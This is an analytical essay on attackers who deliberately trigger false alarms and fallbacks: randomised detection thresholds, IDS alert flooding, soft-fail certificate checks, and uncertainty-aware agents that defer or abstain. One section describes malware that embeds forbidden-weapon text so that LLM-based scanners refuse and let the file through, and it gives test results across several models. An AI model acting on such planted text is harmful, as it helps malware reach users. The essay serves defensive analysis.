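*Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker who reprograms traffic lights to cause as much congestion as possible. Detectors monitor the lights for tampering, and the operator chooses the rate of false alarms and pays to investigate each one. Although the attacker wants to bring traffic to a standstill, the model leaves out the possibility of doing so by deliberately setting off the detectors.

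### Thresholds chosen at random

An attacker who knows the threshold can easily stay just below it. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) models a defender who counts an intruder's attacks on a file server and has to decide whether the intruder is a spy or a spammer. With a fixed threshold of ten attacks, the spy would attack nine times, so the defender picks the threshold at random.

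At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender is equally likely to pick any threshold in a range, including some very high ones. The probabilities are equal because of the spy's payoffs. If one more attack is worth $1 to the spy and getting caught costs $10 (invented figures), the spy is indifferent between eight and nine attacks only if the ninth raises the risk of getting caught by exactly 10 percentage points. So each threshold in the range needs a probability of 10%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) reports that the defender picks high thresholds more often if false alarms do the defender more harm.

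False alarms in the 2012 model come from the spammer, who attacks the file server at a fixed, known rate and doesn't react to the defender. The spammer sets off the detector unintentionally, so no one deliberately forces a fallback in this model either.

Making the attacker indifferent nevertheless works against fakes, and it works very well in the invented example. The company wants every stop to cost the attacker $5.50, and a fixed threshold of 2.75 achieves this for $1,400 a day. Instead, the system could fall back on 91% of cases that score 2.5, with the share rising steadily to 100% at 2.75 and above. A fake that scores 2.5 costs $5 and succeeds 91% of the time, so each success costs $5.50 on average, as it does at every score up to 2.75. This rule costs the company only about $45 a day, because the system still falls back on nearly all the cases it did before. A slightly lower percentage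 would make the attacker lose money.

Randomising also helps against the attacker with a fixed budget. If the company aims for $7 per stop, the system falls back on 71% of cases that score 2.5 and on all cases from 3.5 upwards. The total loss drops from $41,600 a day to about $37,400, which saves seven times as much as the best fixed threshold does.

These results depend on conditions that the example assumes. The system has to make a new random choice for every case, because otherwise an attacker who found a fake that worked could keep reusing it. Fakes with higher scores also have to cost more to make. If attackers can cheaply replay strong signals, randomising is no better than raising the threshold. Some operators could never use such a rule. An airport, for example, would struggle to justify randomly ignoring about one in eleven credible drone sightings if a collision followed.

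### Models of deliberate false alarms

Security engineers have long known that attackers can set off alarms on purpose. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) reports that the FBI warned in March 2001 about Stick, a program that flooded intrusion detectors with alerts. Such a flood works because a detector has to try to tell an operator about every alert.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) comes closest to a game-theoretic treatment. Its attacker mixes real attacks with feints, which are low-effort attacks meant only to raise alerts, so that overloaded staff fail to deal with the real ones. The defender can hide up to three of the next alerts while an operator inspects the current one. In simulations, the best choice lowered the expected loss by 16% to 20%, depending on the type of alert. The inspection times and losses were assumptions, based partly on earlier literature.

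Unlike the models of hiding attackers, this one includes the cost of a feint. The attacker has $270 a day, and a real attack costs 4 cents. If a feint costs a tenth of that, the attacker does best by sending almost entirely feints, and once feints exceed 80% of the total, hiding alerts no longer helps. If a feint costs half as much as a real attack, the attacker does best with roughly equal numbers of each. For any given mixture, more expensive feints also reduce the company's loss, because the budget pays for fewer attacks. Each attack in the model has a fixed price, so doubling the frequency should only double the cost, although Huang and Zhu say that an attacker who wants more damage has to pay exponentially more for a higher frequency.

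Under simplifying conditions, Huang and Zhu also prove that the share of alerts left unresolved depends on the attack rate multiplied by the inspection time, so halving the inspection time offsets a doubling of the attack rate. F and k trade off in the same way in the invented example, where 100 stops at $200 cost the company as much as 200 stops at $100.

Huang and Zhu's model doesn't settle where the threshold should be, however, because it takes the rules that generate alerts as given. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) lets an attacker alter harmless data to raise the false-alarm rate as well as alter dangerous data to escape notice. It limits how far the altered data may differ from the original, but doesn't put a price on altering it. For the detector it studies, one way of altering harmless data works about as well as any other, up to a factor that grows only polynomially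 with the number of observations. A designer can therefore test the detector against that one attack and know roughly how bad any other could be. But a limit on alteration can't represent an attacker who gives up when fakes become too expensive, which is when moving the threshold helps.

*Cyber Threat Screening Using a Queuing-Based Game-Theoretic Approach* studies a problem similar to forced fallbacks. The attacker sends malicious requests to use up a system's resources and inconvenience legitimate users, and the defender has to screen the requests. But the harm comes from a crowded queue, so the attack is closer to flooding a website than to faking evidence of danger.

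Engineers have also tried to limit the number of alarms that get through. The 2008 paper proposes a throttle, which lets through only a certain number of alerts per period, combined with a map of known attack strategies so that the throttle doesn't drop the important alerts. The map is essential because dropping alerts at random can lose money. If the company in the example capped fallbacks at 100 a day and ignored the other 163 alarms at random, it would lose about $5,200 a day more, because an average alarm costs $100 to answer and is still worth $132. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) suggests a throttle that makes a flood more expensive for the attacker as it grows, which changes k but not the threshold.

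### When to change F or k instead

The table uses the same invented figures to compare three remedies: moving to the best fixed threshold, doubling the trigger cost k, and halving F. The last two keep the old threshold of 2.5. Against the replayer, doubling k means doubling the cost of a replay.

| Attacker | Loss per day at the old threshold | Saved by the best fixed threshold | Saved by doubling k | Saved by halving F |
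| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $21,600 | $0 | $0 | $3,100 |
| Spends $1,000 a day whatever happens | $41,600 | $590 | $10,000 | $13,100 |
| Gains $5.50 per stop | $41,600 | $18,600 | $20,000 | $13,100 |
| Sends 200 replays a day | $35,500 | $550 | $6,900 | $10,000 |

The old threshold is badly wrong only for an attacker whose gain per stop is slightly more than the trigger cost. A modest rise in the threshold then ends the attack. The same would be true if the trigger cost jumped just above the old threshold because the attacker needed a new kind of evidence. Against an attacker determined to spend the money, raising k by 3%, from $5 to $5.15, saves as much as the best fixed threshold does. Against an attacker who replays real signals, the old threshold becomes wrong as replays increase, but raising it gives up protection to save a little money.

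These figures exclude the cost of the remedies. Doubling k may require new equipment or a signature on every alarm, while the only loss from changing the threshold is the extra missed dangers. Against the attacker with a fixed budget, doubling k is worth paying for only if it costs the company at most $10,000 a day.

The remedies also differ on days without an attack. A threshold of 2.75 costs the company $1,400 on each such day, and a higher k gives it no benefit. Halving F, for instance with a faster way to check an alarm and resume work, saves $3,100 on those days too. It also allows a slightly lower threshold, so the system catches more real dangers.

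## Fallbacks triggered to clear the way for another attack

In most of the examples so far, the damage ended when the system restarted. Some attackers, though, want a system to stop because it is in their way. A burglar might set off a shop's alarm every night for a week, until the owner gets tired of driving over and switches it off. The owner loses some sleep and petrol to the false alarms, and may then lose the whole stock to the burglar. The burglary is a second harm, meaning damage that the fallbacks make possible or more likely.

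Strictly speaking, F includes the second harm as a new hazard. But an estimate of F based on accidental stops barely includes it, because a burglar is rarely waiting outside when a stop happens by accident. That estimate can therefore be far less than what the attacker gains.

### Malware that makes a scanner refuse

Many development teams now have a language model read unfamiliar software and report whether it is malicious. The scanning program sends the model an instruction to act as a malware analyst, followed by the contents of the file, and the model can't reliably tell where the instruction ends and the file begins. Attackers can exploit this by adding a comment to the malware, a note in the code that the computer skips when it runs the program but the model still reads.

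ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), a post by the security company, describes such a comment in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The comment posed as a request for help with a forbidden weapon. The attackers evidently hoped that a model's guardrail would refuse it and end the scan before reaching the malicious code, which was there to install a loader, a program that fetches more malware. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, the group typically targets transport and energy, and has passed targets on to Sandworm, hackers with links to Russian military intelligence. A refused scan does almost no harm in itself, but it could help an intruder get into an energy company's network and do serious damage.

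In June 2026, the security company Socket found similar text in malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. It had first found 37 malicious files in 19 packages, and SC Media reports that the malware searched developers' computers for passwords and access keys. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) counts 23 more package versions in the wave that followed. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the text can cause refusals or confusion in weak pipelines but is "not a magical bypass". Older methods, such as searching the file for known patterns or watching what the code does, still work.

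Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested the trick by giving one malicious file from a related wave to five general-purpose models through chatbots, programming interfaces and other set-ups. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every set-up, and Gemini's blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen on Cohen's own machine read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the suspicious code when the guardrail replaced its reply with a refusal, so a more capable model would not have helped. These results may change as companies adjust their guardrails.

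Neither ESET nor Cohen names a commercial scanner that let malware through because of such a comment. ESET found an attempt, and Cohen's refusals came from general-purpose models. A scanner built on one of those models might also check the file in other ways.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has broader figures. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 samples from four malware families, collected from January 2025 to July 2026. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, and a typical technique probably does worse. The figure covers more than refusals, because the samples include text that tells the model a file is harmless.

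A success rate of 35% is still attractive when an attempt takes this little effort, and attackers can skip the preparation by copying a comment that already works. Fetterman found one comment copied word for word into nine other scripts by at least four actors within 15 months. Talos also traced one text of this kind to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks, and it appeared in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use by attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026).

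### How a refusal becomes a missed danger

A refusal harms the company only if the scanning program handles it badly. The failure goes like this:

1. The guardrail sees a forbidden topic in the file and refuses.
2. The scanning program receives no verdict from the model.
3. The program blocks a file only if the model reports danger, so it treats the missing verdict as "nothing found".
4. The company installs the malware.

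The refusal is a false fallback, because nobody was trying to build a weapon, and also a missed detection, because the file was malicious. One comment causes both errors because the model and the company guard against different dangers.

Cohen advises companies to treat a refusal as no result and to send the file to another kind of scanner, an isolated test machine, or a person. He would also count the planted text as evidence against the file. Fetterman points out that the text has to be plain for a model to read it, so defenders can always find it too. ESET also advises companies to find out what their tool does when the model refuses, and never to leave the decision to a single model, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026).

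A second check reduces the danger a lot. Suppose the AI scanner would otherwise have caught a certain malicious file, the trick works 35% of the time, and an infection costs $20,000. If the company lets refused files through, the expected loss is $7,000. If a second check catches 90% of them, the expected loss falls to $700. (The $20,000 and the 90% are invented.) This assumes the second check fails for unrelated reasons. It may do worse in practice, because malware authors can test their code on common scanners before releasing it.

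Blocking every refused file would be safer against malware, but it would again let attackers force a fallback with harmless files. Somebody could slip a sentence that triggers a refusal into a comment in a legitimate, widely used package, and every company with that rule would stop installing it. Sending refused files to a person avoids this, but it takes the person's time. ESET warns that attackers may steer AI agents into actions that require human review so they can exploit the delay.

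### Flooding the people who answer alarms

Attackers can also use up that time on purpose, and security researchers have studied this since well before language models. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) tested Snort, an intrusion detector that compares network traffic with a list of known attack patterns. They wrote a program that sent forged traffic matching almost every pattern in Snort's rule files, which set off several hundred kinds of alarm. They tested only one version of Snort, but argued that most detectors of this type had the same weakness.

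Patton and colleagues listed several uses for such alarms. An attacker can hide a real attack among many false ones, make it look as if somebody else is attacking, or set off so many false alarms that nobody trusts the detector's records as evidence. The most patient method is to condition the operator:

1. The attacker repeatedly does something that looks like an attack but is harmless.
2. The administrator investigates, finds nothing, and marks that pattern as a false alarm.
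3. The detector, or the administrator, ignores the pattern from then on.
4. The attacker uses the same pattern for a real attack.

Conditioning needs far fewer alarms than a flood and is harder to notice. Stick, a flooding program that the FBI warned about in 2001, could set off 450 alarms in two seconds. Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognise it, but they couldn't say whether anyone was already using the subtler methods.

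With its threshold at 2.5, the company from the previous section has about 63 alarms a day, and 69% of real dangers set one off. Suppose a person has to check each alarm before the company acts on it, and the staff can check 100 a day, which is normally enough to check them all. An attacker who spends $1,000 on 200 fakes raises the total to 263, so the staff can check only 38% of them. The chance that they catch a real attack drops from 69% to 26%. If a successful attack is worth $10,000 to the attacker, the fakes add about $4,300 to the expected gain.

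This assumes that the staff choose alarms at random. If they work through the alarms in order of arrival, the attacker can start the real attack at the end of the flood, and the staff probably won't reach it that day.

The staff's chance of catching the attack depends on how the company responds:

| Response to the flood | Alarms per day | Chance of catching a real attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 263 | 26% |
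| Raise the threshold to 2.66 | 228 | 28% |
| Double the trigger cost k | 163 | 42% |
| Halve the time it takes to check an alarm | 263 | 53% |

Raising the threshold hardly helps, because it removes some real alarms along with the fakes. Snort judged each packet of data separately, so a single forged packet was enough to set it off. Patton and colleagues proposed raising k by having the detector also check whether the packet belonged to a real connection between two computers, which would force the attacker to fake the whole exchange. They also suggested changing the matching method at random, but expected attackers to adapt. Keeping the patterns secret gives only limited protection.

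### Carrying on when a check gives no answer

Operators who ignore alarms have usually been worn down by them, but designers sometimes decide in advance that a system should carry on whenever its safety check fails to respond. An attacker who can stop the check from responding then doesn't have to fake anything.

Web browsers made this choice when they checked certificates. A certificate is a signed file in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. If a thief may have copied the key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. For years, the main desktop browsers asked the authority's servers about revocation when they connected to a site. In practice, every browser accepted the certificate if no answer came. Engineers call this soft-fail, and they call rejecting the certificate hard-fail.

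Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, argued in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, that this made the check worthless. He compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to the website, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi network. An attacker who can do that can usually also block the browser's request to the authority. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

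Kirk Hall disagreed in a 2017 discussion among browser makers and certificate authorities, and asked for soft-fail checks to come back. He argued that even if 10% of queries got no answer, users would still benefit from a "revoked" answer in the other 90%. Markham (2017), in *Certificate lifetimes*, replied for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, by quoting Langley's seat-belt line. An attacker decides which queries go unanswered, so a check that works 90% of the time when answers go missing by accident may almost never work during an attack.

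Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) covers a case that is harder for the attacker, who controls the traffic to a website but not the browser's connection to the authority. Even then, the attacker can often present an earlier answer from the authority, which stays valid for days, or get a new certificate for the site.

He made an exception for signed programs and documents. Somebody who emails a victim a malicious program with a stolen signature doesn't normally control the victim's internet connection. They would have to gain that control to block the revocation check, which is much harder than sending an email. Soft-fail is therefore worth having when blocking the check takes the attacker a lot of extra work, but it is nearly useless when the attacker can already block it.

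By this test, an AI scanner that lets refused files through is a poor soft-fail check. The malware's author writes the file that the model reads, so they can make the model refuse just by adding a comment.

Hard-fail would have stopped attackers from getting past the check by blocking it, but it would also have made browsers reject many honest sites. Connections sometimes fail for innocent reasons, and hotel Wi-Fi often blocks the authority's servers until the guest has logged in. Langley worried more about deliberate attacks. Anybody who knocked an authority's servers offline would have made a large number of websites unreachable for millions of people at once. Attackers would therefore have targeted those servers, and he doubted that the authorities could afford to defend them.

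Chrome took a third approach. Google compiled a list of the most important revocations and sent it to browsers through Chrome's regular updates. An attacker only has to block a live check during the attack, but to keep a browser from getting the list, they have to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder. An outage at an authority also no longer stops anyone from browsing. The list was incomplete, though, and Langley conceded in 2014 that it couldn't cope with very large numbers of revocations.

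Langley expected the lasting solution to be certificates that expire within days, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless even without a revocation check. The industry has since moved towards this. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate in stages from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Let's Encrypt, one of the largest authorities, shut down its servers for live revocation checks later that year. A thief may still have up to 47 days to use a stolen key, much longer than Langley had in mind. Short lifetimes also bring back a mild form of hard-fail, since a site that can't renew its certificate in time becomes unreachable. An attacker would have to keep an authority offline for days or weeks to exploit that, whereas a hard-fail check would have failed within minutes.

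### Leverage with a second harm

Leverage, F/k, leaves out the burglary. Let H be the size of the second harm, and let r be the amount by which the forced fallbacks raise its probability. If the attacker forces N fallbacks, the leverage becomes

(N × F + r × H) / (N × k)

For a single fallback this is (F + r × H)/k. Because r is an increase in probability, the formula excludes harm the attacker would have done anyway. If the attacker makes the second attack only because of the fallbacks, the denominator should also include the cost of that attack.

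In the malware example, r × H was $7,000 for a company that let refused files through. If a refused scan wastes $1 of someone's time (an invented figure), adding the second harm multiplies the leverage by about 7,000, whatever k is. The second check cuts that multiplier to about 700.

A second harm can change the right threshold in either direction. If the fallback lets the attacker in, the expected second harm adds to F and the threshold should rise. Suppose a guardrail's needless refusal costs $1 and a missed danger costs $9,900, so the formula from the first section gives a threshold of 0.01%. If each needless refusal also causes an average of $99 in second harm, F is $100 and the threshold should be 1%. A better remedy is for the company running the scanner to stop letting refused files through, which makes r small without making the guardrail less cautious.

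If the attacker gets in because the operator reacts to the fallbacks, a higher threshold may be what the attacker wants. Suppose the company from the previous section has a system that falls back without waiting for staff. An attacker spends $1,000 a day on fakes, and raising the threshold from 2.5 to 2.66 saves the company $590 a day. After ten days of this, the attacker makes one real attack that would cost $500,000 if the system missed it. The higher threshold raises the chance of missing it from 31% to 37%, an increase of 5.8 percentage points.

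| | Keep the threshold at 2.5 | Raise it to 2.66 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from ten days of fakes | $200,000 | $194,100 |
| Expected second harm | $0 | $29,200 |
| Total | $200,000 | $223,300 |
| Leverage without the second harm | 20 | 19.4 |
| Leverage with the second harm | 20 | 22.3 |

Raising the threshold looks slightly better than doing nothing if the second harm is left out, but it costs the company $23,300 more once that harm is included. Raising it is worthwhile only if the real attack would cost less than about $101,000. The company can't know whether a real attack is coming, but with $500,000 at stake, a chance of about one in five is enough to make raising the threshold a mistake.

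The risk of missing a real attack doesn't always reverse the decision to raise the threshold. The attacker who gains $5.50 per stop gives up if the threshold goes just above 2.75, which saves the company $18,600 a day, or $186,000 over ten days. Raising it that far increases the chance of missing a real attack by 9.3 percentage points, which adds $46,400 in expected harm if $500,000 is at stake. The company should still raise the threshold unless the missed attack would cost more than about $2 million.

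## Agents that stop or ask for help when uncertain

The systems described so far watch for particular dangers, such as fraud, malware or a drone near a runway. Some researchers want AI agents to stop or ask for help in any situation they can't predict well enough. An attacker can make such an agent stop by creating an unfamiliar situation, without faking a danger, and this may take very little effort. Several of these designs come with proofs about how often the agent stops, and some of the proofs still hold when an attacker picks the situations.

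### An agent that plans for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that judges every plan by its worst plausible result. The agent has a list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions and how much reward follows. It gives each model a probability and updates it after every observation. A 95% pessimistic agent keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds 95%, and ignores the rest. It then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward under any of the kept models is highest.

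Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route or a shortcut (all figures are invented).

| World-model | Probability | Reward from the usual route | Reward from the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 36% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 4% | 0.4 | 0 |

The shortcut has a higher average reward than the usual route, 0.61 against 0.56, so an ordinary agent would take it. The pessimistic agent keeps A and B, which cover 96%, and compares the worst cases. These are 0.2 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the usual route, so the agent takes the usual route.

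Left to itself, this robot might never learn whether the shortcut is safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the agent defer to a mentor. At each step the agent decides whether to defer:

1. It picks one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to their current probabilities.
2. It calculates X, the reward the mentor would get if both were true.
3. It calculates Y, the worst-case reward of its own best plan.
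4. It defers if X is greater than Y plus a random positive number, or if Y is zero.

The random number could, for example, be drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If X is 0.9 and Y is 0.3, the gap is 0.6 and the agent defers 30% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent deferring to its mentor falls to zero over time, and that the agent's own policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's. As observations accumulate, the models the agent keeps come to predict the results of its behaviour correctly, so it has less and less to gain from asking.

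The proof assumes that the true world-model is on the agent's list, and that the mentor's actual policy is on a similar list of guesses about the mentor. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the true rewards must never fall below some fixed positive amount. Cohen and Hutter suggest making the first assumption harmless by listing roughly every world-model that a computer could calculate. But nobody can run the agent with such a list, because the calculations are practical only for very simple lists.

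An attacker is part of the agent's environment, and a world-model can make the next event depend on everything that has happened before. The guarantee therefore covers an attacker whose behaviour matches a model on the list. But it doesn't limit how many deferrals the attacker can force, because the probability of deferring can fall to zero while the total number of deferrals keeps growing. An agent that defers with probability 1/t at step t defers about 14 times in the first million steps, and one that defers with probability 1/√t defers about 2,000 times. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred a finite bound, but knew of none for environments as general as theirs.

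An attacker can also work out from the deferral rule what to fake. With a random number between 0 and 2, widening the gap between X and Y makes the agent defer at most half the time, because the gap can't exceed 1. If the attacker instead makes every plan look as though it might lead to zero reward forever, Y is zero and the agent always defers. The assumption about true rewards ensures that this happens only finitely often, but it can still happen a very large number of times.

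### At most 999 stops

There can be a firm limit on how many times an agent asks for help if it starts with a finite number of hypotheses and gets an answer whenever it asks. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning, KWIK, in which the agent may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times but must otherwise be right, even if an adversary chooses every case.

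Suppose a company has 1,000 suppliers and knows that exactly one of them is a fraud. Its payment agent starts with 1,000 hypotheses, one for each supplier. The number of times it has to stop and ask is at most 999, for the following reasons:

1. The agent keeps a list of all hypotheses that fit every answer so far.
2. If all of them give the same verdict on a new invoice, that verdict is right, because the true hypothesis is on the list. The agent acts on it.
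3. If they disagree, the agent stops and asks, and somebody tells it the truth.
4. At least one hypothesis gave a different verdict, so the agent crosses it off. The true hypothesis always stays.
5. The list starts with 1,000 entries and never has fewer than one, so the agent can cross off a hypothesis at most 999 times.

The argument doesn't depend on who chose the invoices. An attacker could send one in the name of each honest supplier and force all 999 stops, which would cost the company 999 × F, where F is the cost of one needless stop. If F is $100, the company loses at most $99,900. The attacker's leverage is still F/k for each stop, but the exploitable paralysis now has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the attacker's budget. Some of these stops would also have happened anyway, when suppliers sent their first real invoices.

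The maximum number of times an agent has to ask for help depends on what it knows in advance. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them, so a fight breaks out only when the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. An agent that only memorised which groups fight might have to ask about every possible group, and 20 regulars can form more than a million groups. An agent that knows there is one troublemaker and one peacemaker has only 20 × 19 = 380 hypotheses, so it asks at most 379 times. An agent can need few answers even when there are infinitely many hypotheses. For example, if it has to find an unknown point on a map and each answer gives the point's distance from some place, it needs at most three answers.

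Noisy answers raise the maximum number of questions the agent may need to ask. For example, an agent that wants to know the probability that a bent coin lands heads needs only one answer if somebody can tell it the probability. If each answer is the result of one toss, the paper's formula gives 738 questions for an estimate within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

A KWIK agent is extremely cautious. As *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) notes, KWIK corresponds to an infinite penalty for a mistake and a finite penalty for abstaining, provided the learner always sees the right answer. In the formula t = F/(F + M), an infinite M gives a threshold of zero. This caution can require many questions even without an attacker. Suppose a rule requires certain yes-or-no conditions to all hold, and the agent doesn't know which of n conditions matter. An agent that guesses "no" when in doubt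 learns the rule after at most n + 1 mistakes, whereas a KWIK agent may have to ask on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with about a million questions.

### When nobody answers

Step 3 of the proof requires somebody to answer the agent. If nobody does, the agent rules out no hypotheses, so they still disagree about the same invoice the next time it arrives. The attacker can then send that invoice repeatedly, and only the attacker's budget and the time available limit the number of stops.

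Suppose instead that the staff answer each question with probability a, and that the agent stops again whenever a case it is still unsure about comes back. Each hypothesis takes 1/a stops to remove on average, so the expected maximum is 999/a stops. That is 1,998 stops if the staff answer half the questions and 9,990 if they answer one in ten.

A wrong answer to an agent's request for help can make the agent rule out the true hypothesis. If the remaining hypotheses all lead to the same false verdict, the agent stops less often and makes mistakes with complete confidence.

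*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) points out that KWIK treats abstaining as a short-term measure, and instead studies agents for which abstaining can be permanent. The second setting fits a chatbot's refusals better, since they rarely bring feedback.

### When requests for help can die out

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose actions can cause irreparable harm. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole period safely. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was, so it learns only from the mentor.

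The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor took safely in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss from reusing the action is at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant.

Their first result is negative. If the share of steps at which the agent asks for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 over time, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This can happen without an attacker picking the situations, even if they come at random from a fixed range and the agent sees them all in advance.

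An example with invented numbers, and with L equal to 1, shows why. Suppose the range of situations divides into 10,000 sections, each with its own right action, and the agent faces a million situations but asks only 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never get an answer. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions. Each one carries about a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, which leaves the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through safely.

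The positive result requires a restriction on what the mentor's policy might be, and it comes in two versions. One requires the set of possible policies to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The adversary may then choose every situation exactly. The other requires only a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the possible policies include every combination of actions. The adversary can then choose only a probability distribution for each situation, and that distribution can't be too concentrated.

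Under either restriction, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and share of steps spent asking for help both go to zero. It mostly follows a learned policy, but it asks the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever the situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take.

The guarantee is weak over any practical period. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on how many questions the agent asks in T steps grows like T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), ignoring constants and slower-growing factors.

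| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Bound on the share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until the bound falls to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 72% | 10^84 |

The algorithm may ask for help less often than the bound allows, but an attacker can make it ask more often. One part of the bound grows with the greatest distance between any two situations, raised to the power n, where n is how many numbers describe each situation. When n is ten, doubling that distance multiplies this part by 1,024. An attacker who can send the agent strange situations therefore gains a lot by making them very different from one another.

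Their first paper dealt with situations one at a time and left open whether the result extends to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) addresses that case with an algorithm whose regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than time. The agent again asks less often over time, but the total number of questions has no fixed maximum like 999.

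### If stops on the attacker's inputs are free

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) allows the attacker far more and gets much stronger guarantees, because it doesn't count most forced stops as errors. Honest inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and an attacker may inject any number of others. The agent can't tell which are which. For each input, it gives a yes-or-no answer or abstains. Its error is the number of wrong answers on any input plus the number of abstentions on honest inputs, so abstentions on injected inputs don't count.

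Their simplest example is a threshold. Suppose an agent has to learn the highest safe temperature for a machine, and is told after each case whether the temperature was safe. It abstains whenever the temperature lies between the highest value it knows to be safe and the lowest it knows to be unsafe. It never makes a mistake, and over T cases it abstains on at most 2 log T honest ones, which is about 28 when T is a million.

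The gap never closes completely, so an attacker can always pick a temperature inside what remains. If half of a million cases are injected, the agent may abstain on all 500,000. With F at $100, the modeled loss from needless abstentions is at most $2,800, but the abstentions the attacker forces could cost up to $50 million. The model in effect sets F to zero for those forced stops, so it gives the attacker zero leverage on them for any k.

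Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, call abstention without penalty "essentially necessary" for useful guarantees when much of the data may be corrupted. In an older model with a small fixed penalty for every abstention, the loss grows in proportion to the number of attacks. This explains why theorists assume there is no penalty, but it doesn't mean that forced stops do little harm in practice.

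The assumption that abstaining on an injected input does no harm is sometimes realistic. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early. If it abstains, it waits until it knows, so the injected input makes it no slower than it would be without guessing. The assumption also suits a chatbot that refuses an attacker's own question. It doesn't suit the self-driving car that Goel and colleagues mention, which hands control to the driver at an unfamiliar road sign, because the driver has to take over even if an attacker put up the sign. Yu and Blanchard likewise mention human review in medical diagnosis, which takes up a doctor's time whoever caused it.

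These results do limit one kind of forced fallback. An attacker might inject inputs that confuse the agent so much that it abstains on other people's honest requests, and the models count those abstentions against the agent. If the agent knows the distribution of honest inputs, Goel and colleagues keep the expected number of such abstentions to at most 6d, where d is the VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues reduce it to two, with fewer mistakes. For a million inputs and a VC dimension of 10, the bound on mistakes falls from about 1,380 to 480. Unlike KWIK, Goel and colleagues' algorithm keeps its guarantee even if the agent never learns the right answer after abstaining.

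An agent rarely knows the distribution of honest inputs exactly. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, without this knowledge, mistakes and needless abstentions together must grow at least like the square root of T, even for some very simple kinds of rule. Blanchard and colleagues find the exact trade-off for attackers who fix their inputs in advance. For any α from 0 up to 1, an agent can keep its mistakes to around T^α if it accepts around d × T^(1−α) abstentions on honest inputs, and no algorithm can do better in general. For attackers who react to the agent's actions, matching results exist only for certain kinds of rule.

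With a million inputs, d = 1 and α = 1/2, this gives about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 needless abstentions, ignoring constants. If the attacker injected half the inputs, each injected input caused an average of 0.002 needless abstentions on honest requests. The leverage through this channel is then 0.002 × F/k, if abstaining on the attacker's own inputs does no harm.

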